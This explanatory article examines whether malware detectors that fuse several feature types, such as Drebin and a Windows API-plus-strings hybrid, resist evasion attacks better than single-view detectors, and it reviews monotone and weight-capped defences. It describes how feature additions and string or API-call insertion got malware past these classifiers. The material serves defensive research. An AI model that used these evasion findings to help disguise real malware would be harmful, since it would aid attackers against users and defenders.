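# Are malware detectors that combine several kinds of features harder to evade than single-modality detectors?

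## What malware detectors examine and how evasion is measured

Malware is software designed to harm a computer or its user, for example by stealing data or locking files. A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign. The oldest detectors search files for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, so they miss malware with no catalogued signature. Many newer detectors use a machine learning model, trained on programs already known to be malicious or benign, to score new programs.

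Some malware detectors use one kind of evidence, such as the permissions an app requests. Others combine several kinds, and their designers often expect these to be harder to evade because an attacker would have to disguise the program in several respects at once. That expectation is reasonable but easy to test badly, because the result depends a good deal on what the researchers changed in the malware and which simpler detector they chose for comparison.

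### The evidence in a program

Static analysis examines a program's file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs or emulates the program and records what it does, usually inside a sandbox (an isolated machine where it can do no damage). A hybrid detector uses both. Static analysis is fast, but *Cross-Domain Malware Detection via Probability-Level Fusion of Lightweight Gradient Boosting Models* (2025) describes it as highly vulnerable to obfuscation and to packing, which compresses or encrypts code until the program runs. Dynamic analysis can get past packing, but it takes more time and computing power, a short run may exercise only a small part of the code, and some malware stays idle when it detects a sandbox.

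A view, or modality, is one kind of evidence about a program. One view of an Android app is its manifest, a file that every app must include. Android Developers' *App manifest overview* explains that the manifest declares the app's components, permissions and intent filters. An intent is a message asking a component to act, and an intent filter describes how a component can be started. Permissions cover things such as location and the camera, and Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains that the user has to grant them explicitly. Another view is the app's bytecode, its compiled instructions. An analyst can use the bytecode to list the API calls (requests to functions that the operating system provides, such as sending a text message), the strings (embedded text such as web addresses and file names) and the call graph (a map of which function calls which).

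The structure of a Windows program file is informative. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 Windows detectors, describes a file that begins with headers, followed by a table of sections. The sections come next and hold code, resources and data. The file may end with extra bytes that Windows ignores when it loads the program. It also names the system functions it imports. Running the program reveals its network traffic, its file operations and the processes it starts.

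The boundaries between views are partly a matter of convention. In *McNdroid*, a collection of 858,859 Android apps, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) count three views: static features, sandbox behaviour and the call graph. Their static view includes permissions, intents, API calls and network addresses, which other researchers would count separately. In *Malformer*, Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026) count four views of a Windows program: disassembled text, a graph of the code, an image and an audio signal. The image and the audio are both renderings of the file's bytes, so a change to the bytes can affect both. The number of views a detector is said to combine is therefore a poor guide to how many separate things an attacker must alter.

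### From features to a verdict

A model takes numbers as input, so software first converts each program into a feature vector, a list in which each position records one property. In the simplest case, 1 means the property is present and 0 means it is absent. These lists can be long. Kamol and colleagues began with 501,525 possible static features and kept 2,390 after dropping those that hardly varied between apps.

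Training requires labelled examples. Kamol and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. Training adjusts the model's weights until its scores separate the two groups. In a toy linear model, a permission to send text messages might add 0.5 to the score, and a call that loads new code at run time might add 0.4. A permission to use the camera might subtract 0.1, because camera apps in the training data were mostly harmless. An app with the first two properties scores 0.9, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags it.

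The negative weight is a weakness because an attacker can lower the score by adding a harmless property without changing how the program behaves. Monotone detectors rule this out by construction, since adding features can never lower their malware score. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms, so Ponte and colleagues set it, where the model allowed, so that 1% of benign programs trigger an alarm.

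### Where the views join

Fusion is the step that combines the views into one verdict, and it can happen in three places.

Joining at the input means putting the feature lists end to end (concatenation) and training a single model on the result. If an app's permissions give the list 1, 0, 1 and its API calls give 0, 1, the joined list is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Joined this way, the three views of Kamol and colleagues make a list of 22,666 numbers: 2,390 static, 17,483 from the sandbox and 2,793 from the call graph.

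A detector can also combine views after learning a representation of each. A separate neural network condenses each view into a short vector, and a further network processes the vectors together. *DMLDroid* (2025), an Android detector with three views, turns each view into 128 numbers, so concatenating them gives 384. Other methods in the same work use attention, gates or learned weights to give the views unequal influence.

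Detectors that combine features at the final decision run a separate model on each kind of feature, then merge the models' outputs. *Multimodal Techniques for Malware Classification* (2025) reports an example for Windows files in which one model examines the headers and another the sections. A small final classifier takes their probabilities as input, and the best pairs were about 1% more accurate than the best single model. Simpler rules need no further training. A majority vote flags a program when most of the models flag it, while an any-vote needs only one.

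Where a detector combines its views affects what an attack on one view can achieve. A linear model on a concatenated list adds all the features into one sum, so enough harmless-looking permissions can outweigh damning API calls. In an any-vote, which flags a program if any component does, lowering the permission model's score does not change the API model's vote. However, an any-vote can raise more false alarms. If three components each independently flag 1% of benign programs, the any-vote flags 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%. If they all err on the same programs, the figure stays at 1%.

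### What counts as an evasion attack

An evasion attack changes a malicious program so that a trained detector calls it benign while the program still works. The better-known attacks on image classifiers can alter a photograph's pixels slightly and still leave a valid photograph, but random changes to a program's instructions usually make it crash.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a realistic attack:

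- The attacker can use only the changes actually available. In software it is often possible to add features and impossible to remove them, since the malware needs the API calls that do its work.
- The behaviour that matters must survive. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers fall back on tests.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
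- The change must withstand ordinary clean-up before scoring. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that one earlier attack only added entries to the Android manifest, which kept the app working, but a defender could strip out the unused permissions.

For Windows, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adding a section to a program, which is easy to automate, and removing an imported function, which requires source code that someone renting malware from its developer may not have. Of the requirements an attack must meet, keeping the program working is the one that published attacks most often check only partly. *DroidBreaker* (2026) compares earlier attacks on Android detectors, finds their functionality tests incomplete, and concludes that the problem of keeping altered apps working is far from solved.

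Obfuscation is related to evasion. It rewrites a program to hide its content from analysis, without targeting a particular detector, and honest developers use it to protect their code. Pierazzi and colleagues treat it as one special case of modifying a program. A detector that copes with obfuscated malware has handled changes, perhaps large ones, that were not chosen to lower the detector's score.

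Experiments also differ in what the researchers alter. In a feature-space attack, they edit only the list of numbers that represents a program, while in a problem-space attack they edit a real program and extract its features again. Editing the list is quicker and gives tighter experimental control, but the edited list may not correspond to any program that could run, so a successful attack can overstate the danger. Changing a real program also changes features the attacker wasn't targeting, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, code added to change one feature brings its own API calls, strings and call-graph edges. This complicates the distinction that matters most for multimodal detectors, between a one-view attack, which changes the features of only one view, and an all-view attack, which changes the features of every view the detector uses. A one-view attack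 is easy to define in a feature list. In a working app, adding manifest entries comes close to one, but adding code usually doesn't.

An adaptive attack is designed against the specific detector being tested, including its defences, while an oblivious attack ignores the defences. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then fell to better ones; one research team circumvented 13 of them. The same happened to PAD-SMA, an Android detector that pairs a malware model with a second model for spotting tampered inputs. It had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested it with a stronger adaptive attack on the feature vector, which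 succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than 10 features changed and 94.56% with no limit on changes. These are feature-space results, so the rate for working apps may be lower. They still show that a high score against many attacks is weak evidence of robustness if all of the attacks were poorly matched to the detector.

### Counting the misses

A hypothetical detector A, tested on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs, flags 900 of the malicious ones and 10 of the benign ones. Its recall, the share of malware it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign programs it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged programs that are malicious, is 900 of 910, or 98.9%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.94.

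Now an attacker modifies the malware, and 360 of the 900 programs that detector A used to catch get through, so the attack success rate is 40%. *PhantomCall* (2026), like most work on malware, computes this rate only over malware that the detector caught before the attack, since the rest was already getting through without modification. Detector B, shown beside A in the table, is weaker. It caught only 600 programs before the attack and missed 60 of those after it.

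| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged before the attack | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Benign programs flagged | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| F1 before the attack | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Malware flagged after the attack | 540 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% |
| F1 after the attack | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Detectors A and B catch the same amount of malware under attack, and A is much better without an attack, yet B looks four times as robust by attack success rate. Attack success rate should therefore be reported with the recall before the attack. It should also be reported with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every program has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. Even a 1% false positive rate is high in practice. Among 10,000 programs of which 100 are malicious, detector A would catch 90 and raise 99 false alarms.

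A detector's scores on unmodified files are a poor guide to how well it resists evasion. Ponte and colleagues attacked their detectors by rewriting or injecting bytes in 5,000 programs, and summarised the detection rate across attacks of growing size as a robustness score from 0 to 1. MalConv, a neural network that takes raw bytes as input, had an F1 of 0.99 on unmodified files and a robustness of 0.18. A network that treats each file as an image had an F1 of 0.97 and a robustness of 0.01.

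A decision-tree model trained on the EMBER features had the highest robustness in the benchmark, 0.80. These hand-designed features combine header data, section properties, imported functions, and byte and string statistics, so the model is multimodal by the definitions above. Its score does not settle whether combining features makes detectors harder to evade, because BBDnn, a network that takes in only raw bytes, reached 0.79, and the tree model differs from the networks in many ways besides its number of views.

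Gains from fusion on clean data need the same caution. Without any attack, Howard and colleagues' four-view detector reached 98.3% accuracy, 4.6 to 17.6 points above the one-view and two-view detectors they compared it with. Kamol and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 and tested on later ones, by which time malware had changed naturally. For one tree-based model, the best fusion had an F1 score of 92.6 (out of 100) on apps from 2014, against 91.6 for the best single view. On apps from 2018 to 2025, the scores were 47.9 and 35.7. The later gain is sizeable, but the standard deviations in that period were above 24 points and the fused score is the best of several configurations. When the researchers retrained a detector monthly on newly labelled apps, static features alone did as well as fusion, at 70.5 against 70.0.

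### Harder to evade than what?

Suppose an attacker changes only an app's permissions, and three detectors all work at a 1% false positive rate. In this invented example, a permissions-only detector drops from catching 850 malware samples to 150, an API-only detector stays at 800, and a detector that combines both kinds of features drops from 930 to 600. Under this attack, the combined detector is harder to evade than the permissions-only detector but easier to evade than the API-only one.

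The combined detector is clearly harder to evade than a detector that uses only the attacked view, at 600 against 150. This comparison is easy to make, and it is reasonable because a defender who must choose one view in advance may choose the one the attacker targets. But it is a weak test, since any detector that draws part of its score from evidence the attacker hasn't changed should pass it.

The fused model did worse than the best untouched view alone. The defender would have caught 200 more malicious programs by ignoring the permissions. The attack on one view made the fused model miss programs that the other view could have identified, so the model did not benefit from the redundancy that justified building it. Flagging a program when either of two separate detectors flagged it would still have caught at least 800 malicious programs, with a false positive rate between 1% and 2%. Vassilev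 and colleagues report that this failure is common in multimodal models. They find that redundant information does not necessarily protect against an attack on a single modality, and that training on clean data alone does not seem to help. When an attack changes every view, the closest comparison is with the single view that best resists an attack of equal effort.

The remaining comparison is with a single-view detector built to resist attack, for instance through monotone design or through adversarial training, which adds evasive examples to the training data. Fusion takes extra extraction time and loses programs that some tool fails to process. Kamol and colleagues began with about 1.5 million apps and kept only the 858,859 for which every view could be extracted. A defender could put that effort into hardening one view instead. Few multimodal papers make this comparison, and it requires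 a good hardened detector, because hardening doesn't always help. In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, every variant of MalConv and BBDnn with a mathematical robustness guarantee scored lower under attack than the plain network, even though the plain networks faced attacks aimed directly at them and the guaranteed variants faced only attacks built for other models. The same treatment mostly helped two weaker networks.

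## Drebin and its successors: many feature types in one list

Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), an Android detector, is the clearest example of combining feature types at the input, and many later Android detectors reuse its features. It was designed to run on a phone. Phones lacked the computing power to monitor apps as they ran, so Drebin used static analysis and collected as many kinds of feature as it could extract quickly.

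### Eight sets of features, one sum

Drebin draws four sets of features from the manifest and four from the app's code. Arp and colleagues also listed the five features that contributed most to detecting each of the 20 largest malware families in their data. The last column counts the families whose top five includes a feature from each set.

| Feature set | Source | What it records | Families (of 20) |
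|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | Manifest | Hardware the app asks for, such as the camera or GPS | 4 |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | Every permission the app lists | 20 |
| App components | Manifest | Names of its screens, background services and other parts | 7 |
| Filtered intents | Manifest | System messages it listens for, such as a restart of the phone | 5 |
| Restricted API calls | Code | Calls that Android guards with a permission | 2 |
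| Used permissions | Code | Requested permissions that those calls actually need | 1 |
| Suspicious API calls | Code | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device's ID | 15 |
| Network addresses | Code | Web addresses, host names and IP addresses | 10 |

Drebin represents each app as a single list of 0s and 1s, about 545,000 long, with one position for each distinct string, such as the name of a permission or a web address. A linear support vector machine, a standard method that finds the widest gap between two groups of examples, learns a weight for each position. Drebin then adds up the weights of the features an app contains.

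Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, training on a random two-thirds and testing on the rest. Drebin caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Three earlier detectors that used only requested permissions caught between 10% and 50% at the same false positive rate. The team rebuilt one of the three with the same kind of linear model as Drebin and gave it every permission, which makes it close to a single-view control. Adding the other seven feature sets clearly helped against unmodified malware.

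The 94% is a poor guide to Drebin's performance on newer apps. On that mix of apps, it equals an F1 of about 87 out of 100. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained Drebin on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it every month, and measured an F1 of 30.5 on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Part of the gap comes from differences in the data and in the number of features kept, and part from testing on apps newer than the training set, which Arp and colleagues did not do because they split their apps at random.

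### Why a long list can rest on a few entries

In 2017, researchers trained neural networks on all eight of Drebin's feature sets, and the networks were nearly as accurate as Drebin on unaltered apps. The researchers then added up to 20 manifest features to each malicious app's feature list and changed nothing else. Between 63% and 69% of the malware that the networks had caught now evaded detection, depending on how much malware the training batches contained. The changes used only 89 distinct features. Retraining on altered samples gave mixed results. For one network, retraining on 100 altered samples cut the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but using more samples raised it to 79%.

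This attack didn't change the suspicious calls recorded in the code features. A network trained on only the four code feature sets would have been almost immune to it, so the fused network is probably easier to evade this way than a code-only one. The researchers didn't train a code-only network, so the size of the difference is unknown. Researchers have since tested a manifest attack on DMLDroid too, which learns a separate representation of each view before joining them.

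Much of the result comes from adding all the evidence into one sum, as a linear model does. Herzog and colleagues show that a neural network using the same feature list begins the same way. Its first layer adds up a learned vector for each feature, and positive and negative contributions cancel. In DeepDrebin, a network of this type, some internal units push the score towards malware when active. Their strongest attack reduced the share of those units active in the average malicious app from 28% to 13%.

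The weights are also uneven, and most of the list contributes little to any one verdict. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) cut the list to the 10,000 features that best distinguished malware from benign apps. Of these, 9,348 were component names, suspicious API calls and network addresses, and 152 were requested permissions. Yet permissions appear in the top five for every family in the table above.

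The eight sets overlap as well. FakeInstaller, the largest family in Drebin's data, sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Four of its five most heavily weighted features are the permission to send messages, two API calls that send them, and an entry for telephone hardware that Android adds automatically when an app requests such a permission. These features come from four different sets but record the same behaviour. Drebin also derives the set of used permissions from the API calls, so that set adds little independent evidence. An attacker who could hide the message-sending behaviour would weaken several sets at once.

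### Spreading the weight

Demontis and colleagues hardened Drebin by limiting how much any one feature can affect the score. Their detector, Sec-SVM, trains as Drebin does but keeps every weight between a fixed lower and upper bound, so training has to spread the evidence over many features. If an attacker changes k features, the score can fall by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights, so the average fall per change can't exceed the largest absolute weight.

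Suppose two detectors both give a malicious app a score of 3 and flag any app that scores 0 or more. The first detector gives two harmless features weights of −2 and −1.5, so adding both to the app lowers its score to −0.5 and it gets through. The second detector keeps every weight between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding six features can lower the score only to 0, which is still flagged, so the attacker must add at least seven. The cap also means that the original score of 3 came from at least six features, and hiding one or two suspicious calls lowers it by at most 1.

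The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. When the attacker knew all the weights, changing two features cut the standard detector's recall to 60% at a 1% false positive rate, while the same drop in Sec-SVM took fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold gain, though the two figures give about seven and a half. Sec-SVM caught only slightly less unmodified malware. The team edited feature lists and did not rebuild the apps, but the case for the defence is stronger with real apps because each extra change could break the program.

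They also trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, again using 10,000 of them. Its largest weight was also 0.5, so one change could lower its score by no more than in the version with all eight feature sets. That limit came from the cap on weights. The extra sets improved detection of unmodified malware, and the manifest-only version caught significantly less of it.

Having several feature sets did seem to help against obfuscation. Demontis and colleagues used a commercial tool to apply seven kinds of obfuscation to about 1,500 malicious apps, without tailoring the changes to evade the detector. The heaviest kinds removed many code features but left the manifest mostly intact, and recall at 1% false positives never fell below 90%. It is hard to say how much of this robustness came from the manifest without a code-only detector for comparison.

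Capping the weights forces an attacker to make more changes, but it doesn't limit how far detection can fall. When Demontis and colleagues allowed many changes, the altered malware had almost the same mix of features as benign apps. They concluded that no learning method could then separate the two, and that the weakness lay in the choice of features.

Herzog and colleagues re-tested Drebin, Sec-SVM and ten other detectors on the same 10,000 features, against five attacks that only add content taken from benign apps. Each attack could make up to 100 additions, and one addition can switch on several features. The strongest attack, which had full knowledge of the model, evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM 100% of the time. Random additions by an attacker with no knowledge of the features still evaded Drebin for 66.8% of the malware it had caught, and Sec-SVM for 68.5%. The strongest attack evaded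 ten of the eleven non-monotone detectors at least 95.7% of the time. It evaded the eleventh, RAMDA, a network with an added check for unusual apps, 64.4% of the time.

All eleven detectors combine manifest and code features, and that breadth did not protect them from a determined attacker. But the attacker's budget is generous, and the researchers used precomputed effects of each addition on the features instead of building and running every altered app. The results are better evidence of the worst case than of what a typical malware author would manage.

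Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found similar weaknesses in other hardened Android detectors using feature-space attacks. Four of the detectors pair the malware model with a second model that looks for tampered inputs. All four failed more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, and every time with 20. Two networks hardened by adversarial training were harder to evade with small changes, but the attack succeeded 99.45% and 96.62% of the time when there was no limit on changes. PAD-SMA, the strongest detector in the comparison, missed 89.79% of the malware it had previously detected when 50 features were changed.

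### Making additions useless

A monotone detector removes the gain from adding features altogether. Building one takes two choices, and the guarantee follows from them:

1. Use only features that the attacker can switch on or increase, and cannot switch off or reduce.
2. Constrain the model so that raising any input never lowers the score. In a linear model, this means no negative weights. Neural networks and decision trees can follow the same rule with suitable constraints in training.
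3. Any change the attacker makes now moves some inputs up and none down, so the score rises or stays where it is. Malware above the threshold remains above it, however many changes the attacker makes.

The rule makes some legitimate apps harder to clear. In the toy linear model, the permission to send text messages and the call that loads new code gave a malicious app a score of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.6, but a legitimate messaging app may have both features too. An ordinary detector could clear that app because it also contains, say, a backup service with a weight of −0.4. The monotone detector ignores the backup service, so its operator must either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

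*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* formalizes this argument. It defines a detector as robust to a set of changes if no sequence of them can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. Monotone features with a monotone model guarantee this. The paper also proves a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably recoded features. In principle, then, monotonicity need not reduce accuracy if someone finds the right recoding, but the proof does not show how to find a detector that is both robust and accurate.

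Its experiments on Windows programs show how far practice falls short. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs and tested on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 benign ones. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, so random guessing gives 50%. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, and counted the share it still caught under all eight.

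Monotone boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) had 100% robustness and an AUC of 76.2% on 40 features chosen because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them. Without the monotone constraint, the same trees had 99.0% robustness and an AUC of 92.3%. On the much larger EMBER set, the monotone trees had an AUC of 92.7% but only 73.5% robustness, slightly worse than the 75.0% of the unconstrained trees. A monotone model's guarantee holds only if its inputs can't fall, but EMBER includes proportions, such as how common each byte is, and adding bytes of one kind lowers the proportion of the others.

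Gimenez and colleagues preferred an unconstrained random forest on the 40 features, which had an AUC of 94.6% and a robustness of 98.5%. That is a sensible choice for a detector in use, but the robustness figure comes from only eight attacks, which had 60 seconds each and could see only the detector's output, whereas the monotone models' guarantee covers every change of the permitted kind.

They also built ERDALT, which tries to learn the recoding from 1,033 examples of altered programs. If an attacker swaps one system function for an equivalent, the count of each changes but their total does not. ERDALT's first layer learns such totals, and a monotone network scores them. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%. Its protection is only empirical, since it covers the alterations in its training examples and may fail on new ones. Random forests trained only on features that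 no example attack had lowered scored higher on both measures, at 95.2% and 100%.

PEberus, which combines several static Windows detectors, includes a monotone model among them.

### A cheaper monotone detector

The price is high for Android too. Herzog and colleagues made monotone versions of three standard detectors on Drebin's features. F1 fell from 30.5 to 23.6 for the linear model, from 38.1 to 23.9 for boosted trees and from 37.5 to 13.1 for the neural network. Their own design, MalSets, tries to keep the guarantee at a lower price by changing how the detector combines features:

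1. A general-purpose text model converts each feature string, such as the name of a permission, into 3,072 numbers. The detector can therefore use strings that never appeared in its training data.
2. A small neural network turns those into 200 numbers. It processes each feature separately, so adding one feature can't change the numbers for another.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value that any feature in the app produced.
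4. A final linear layer with no negative weights turns the 200 values into a score.

Step 3 replaces the sum with a maximum. If one feature gives the pair 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.2 and 0.7, the app's pair is 0.9 and 0.7. Adding a harmless feature with 0.3 and 0.4 leaves the app's pair unchanged, and a feature with larger values could only raise its values. The older monotone networks had to constrain every layer, but MalSets constrains only the last one, so the network in step 2 is unconstrained.

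Step 1 addresses a different problem, the strings that the feature list leaves out. Of the distinct strings in the test period, 85% had never occurred in the training year, and the usual list of 10,000 features covered a median of 27% of an app's strings. Missing strings are especially harmful to a monotone detector. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious app that the detector can use, the detector must score the benign app at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found this problem in 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the detector uses every string.

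They tested on Hypercube, a set of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. They trained the detectors on the first year and reported results for the last 30 months. Each month, they updated each detector with analysts' labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. The third column below gives the share of originally detected malware that evaded the detector under the strongest attack. The last column gives F1 when the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps were included in the monthly updates.

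| Detector | F1, no attack | Share evaded | F1, continuing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 64.4% | 25.2 |
| DRMD (best earlier detector without an attack) | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 |
| Monotone linear model | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the constraint in step 4 | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
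| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

MalSets beat the older monotone detectors by at least 14.5 points. The zeros in the third column follow from the mathematics, so the attack that Herzog and colleagues adapted to the MalSets architecture mainly checks that the implementation is correct. The F1 scores are more informative. Removing the monotonicity constraint still raises clean F1 by almost ten points, from 38.4 to 48.1. Under continuing attack, the unconstrained version recovered to 36.7 by learning from the altered apps, within training-run variation of the constrained version's 38.4. In a harsher test, where altered apps also stayed out of the analysts' selection, it fell to 30.3.

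The maximum in step 3 seems to account for most of the gain. A version with the same constraint but only the standard 10,000 features and no text model reached 36.9. With 100,000 features it reached 40.5, a little better than MalSets, though its confidence scores predicted its errors less reliably. The evidence comes from one app store, and an F1 of 38.4 is still poor. An operator who expects few targeted attacks would do better with the unconstrained model.

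### Changes that monotonicity does not cover

The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker can still lower the score by removing or hiding suspicious features, as obfuscation does to the code features. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, but note that removing benign features doesn't help the attacker either. How far an attacker can remove malicious features without breaking the app is an open problem. Code that an app downloads or decrypts after installation is another gap, as it is for any static detector.

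Some types of feature are much harder for an attacker to remove than others. Demontis and colleagues consider it impossible to remove permissions or intent filters without limiting what the app can do, but an app can encrypt its web addresses and decrypt them at run time. They warn that hiding API calls is risky, because a mistake can crash the app and the hiding code may look suspicious. A monotone detector that relies on permissions therefore has a stronger guarantee in practice than one that relies on web addresses, even though the same theorem applies to both.

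Monotonicity also doesn't protect the training data. An attacker who gets benign apps with malicious features into the training set could cause the detector to give those features less weight. Herzog and colleagues identify this kind of poisoning as a risk for MalSets.

### What a fair single-view detector looks like

The obvious single-view rival to a detector that combines several parts of the manifest and the code is a monotone model that uses only the manifest. Additions to the manifest could not lower its score, and the malware needs the permissions it requests. Such a model would have been immune to the attack that got 63% to 69% of malware past networks using all eight feature sets. Neither Demontis and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues built one. The closest is the manifest-only Sec-SVM, which limits how much each addition can lower the score but still allows some reduction.

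A monotone permission-only detector would have low recall without an attack, since the permission-only detectors in Drebin's comparison caught at most half of the malware. Under attack, though, it could still catch more than a fused detector. For example, if a fused detector starts with 94% recall and an attack defeats 65% of its detections, its recall falls to 33%. If the permission-only detector starts at 40%, it would stay at 40%.

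A fair test of a detector that adds sandbox behaviour or a call graph to a static view as broad as Drebin's list compares it with a hardened detector that uses that whole list. MalSets is the strongest candidate in Herzog and colleagues' results. Beating the original Drebin under attack shows very little, since its F1 fell to zero.

A fair comparison also requires the single-view and fused detectors to have similar amounts of information. Herzog and colleagues gained between 3.5 and 4.3 F1 points for most of their monotone detectors by lengthening the feature list from 10,000 to 100,000 entries, without adding new kinds of features. Demontis and colleagues handled this well by giving their manifest-only detector 10,000 features, as many as the detector with all eight feature sets. A single-view detector limited to a few hundred permissions might perform worse than a fused one simply because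 its list is shorter.

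## A Windows classifier that combines API calls and strings, attacked on one view and on both

The fused networks trained on Drebin's features were attacked only through the manifest, and the researchers built no code-only network to compare them with. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues made the equivalent comparisons for Windows programs in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017, revised 2018). They trained one detector on API calls, another on strings and a hybrid on both. They attacked each single-view detector, then the hybrid through each view separately and through both together.

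### Two branches and one sum

The dynamic branch processes the API calls that a program makes in a sandbox, in order. The sandbox recorded 314 types of call. The branch uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The detector splits longer recordings into windows of 140 calls and flags the program if any window looks malicious.

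The static branch uses the printable strings in the program's file, which can reveal the libraries it loads or the files it modifies. Its input records which of the dataset's 20,000 most frequent strings each file contains, and two small network layers condense that list.

Each branch ends in 128 numbers. A single output layer multiplies the 256 numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the program is malicious:

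probability = σ(b + S + D)

S and D are the weighted sums from the static and dynamic branches, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The model combines the two views after each branch has learned its own representation, but it only adds S and D, so one branch can outweigh the other, as in Drebin's linear sum.

Rosenberg and colleagues started with 500,000 files, half of them malicious, and ran each one in the sandbox for two minutes. They dropped programs that made 15 calls or fewer or showed signs of looking for a sandbox, which left about 400,000 files. They lacked the hardware to train the hybrid on all of these, so they used a smaller sample with the same mix: 54,000 files for training, 6,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing, with half of each set malicious. The test files were several months newer than the training files, and a fifth of the malware families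 appeared only in the test set, so the test was more realistic than Drebin's random split.

On unmodified files, the API-only detector was 92.48% accurate, the strings-only detector 96.19% and the hybrid 96.94%. The hybrid made about a fifth fewer errors than the strings-only detector and about three-fifths fewer than the API-only detector.

### What got through

The API attack only added calls to the recorded ones, and the string attack only added strings from the set of 20,000. Both left the malware's own calls and strings in place. The last column is 100% minus the attack success rate.

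| Detector | View attacked | Attack success rate | Detected malware still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls only | API calls | 96.03% | 3.97% |
| Strings only | Strings | 77.33% | 22.67% |
| Hybrid | API calls | 45.95% | 54.05% |
| Hybrid | Strings | 68.66% | 31.34% |
| Hybrid | Both | 82.27% | 17.73% |

When the attack changed one view, the hybrid kept more of its detections than the detector that used only that view, but it did much worse than the detector that used only the other, unchanged view. Under the API attack, the strings-only detector would have caught at least 92% of the malware, while the hybrid caught at most 54%. Under the string attack, the API-only detector would have caught at least 85%, and the hybrid at most 31%. The minimums for the single-view detectors follow from their accuracy, because on a test set that is half malicious, accuracy is the average of recall and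 the share of benign files cleared. For example, the strings-only detector's accuracy of 96.19% means a recall of at least 92.38%.

In the harder test, an attack on both views, the hybrid kept 17.73% of its detections, compared with 3.97% for the API-only detector and 22.67% for the strings-only detector. The hybrid had slightly better recall than the strings-only detector on unmodified malware, but under attack it caught fewer malicious programs, at most 177 of every 1,000 compared with at least 209.

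The string attack alone also got 68.66% of the detected malware past the hybrid, and attacking the API calls as well added less than 14 percentage points. For most of this malware, then, the attacker only had to disguise one kind of feature.

### Why the hybrid came out between the two

The sum in the output layer can explain both results. Suppose a detector flags any program with a total above 0, the string attack lowers the string term S by 2.5, and the API attack lowers the API term D by 3. A malicious program starts with S at 3 and D at 2. After both attacks, S is 0.5 and D is −1, so a strings-only detector still flags the program and an API-only detector misses it. The hybrid's total falls from 5 to −0.5, so the hybrid misses it too. If the program had stronger string evidence, with S starting at 4, the hybrid's total would end at 0.5 and the hybrid would flag it, while the API-only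 detector would still miss it.

The hybrid does better than the API-only detector because its string evidence sometimes survives the attack. It does worse than the strings-only detector because it also counts the altered API calls, which are now evidence that the program is harmless. The API-only detector lost 96.03% of its detections, so the hybrid's dynamic branch probably scored nearly every attacked program as harmless. This explanation is inferred from the design and the success rates, and the branches' scores may differ from those of the single-view detectors because the two branches were trained together.

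Flagging a file whenever either single-view detector flags it would avoid this problem, though it would probably raise more false alarms. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this rule.

### Why the two views gave unequal protection

Combining the views cut the success rate of the API attack by 50 points and that of the string attack by less than 9. The simplest explanation is that the classifier relied mostly on strings because they were more accurate on their own, and that the API evidence was too weak to expose malware whose strings the attacker had changed. Strings are static features, and *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) also reports higher F1 scores for static features than for dynamic ones, with only a marginal gain from combining them.

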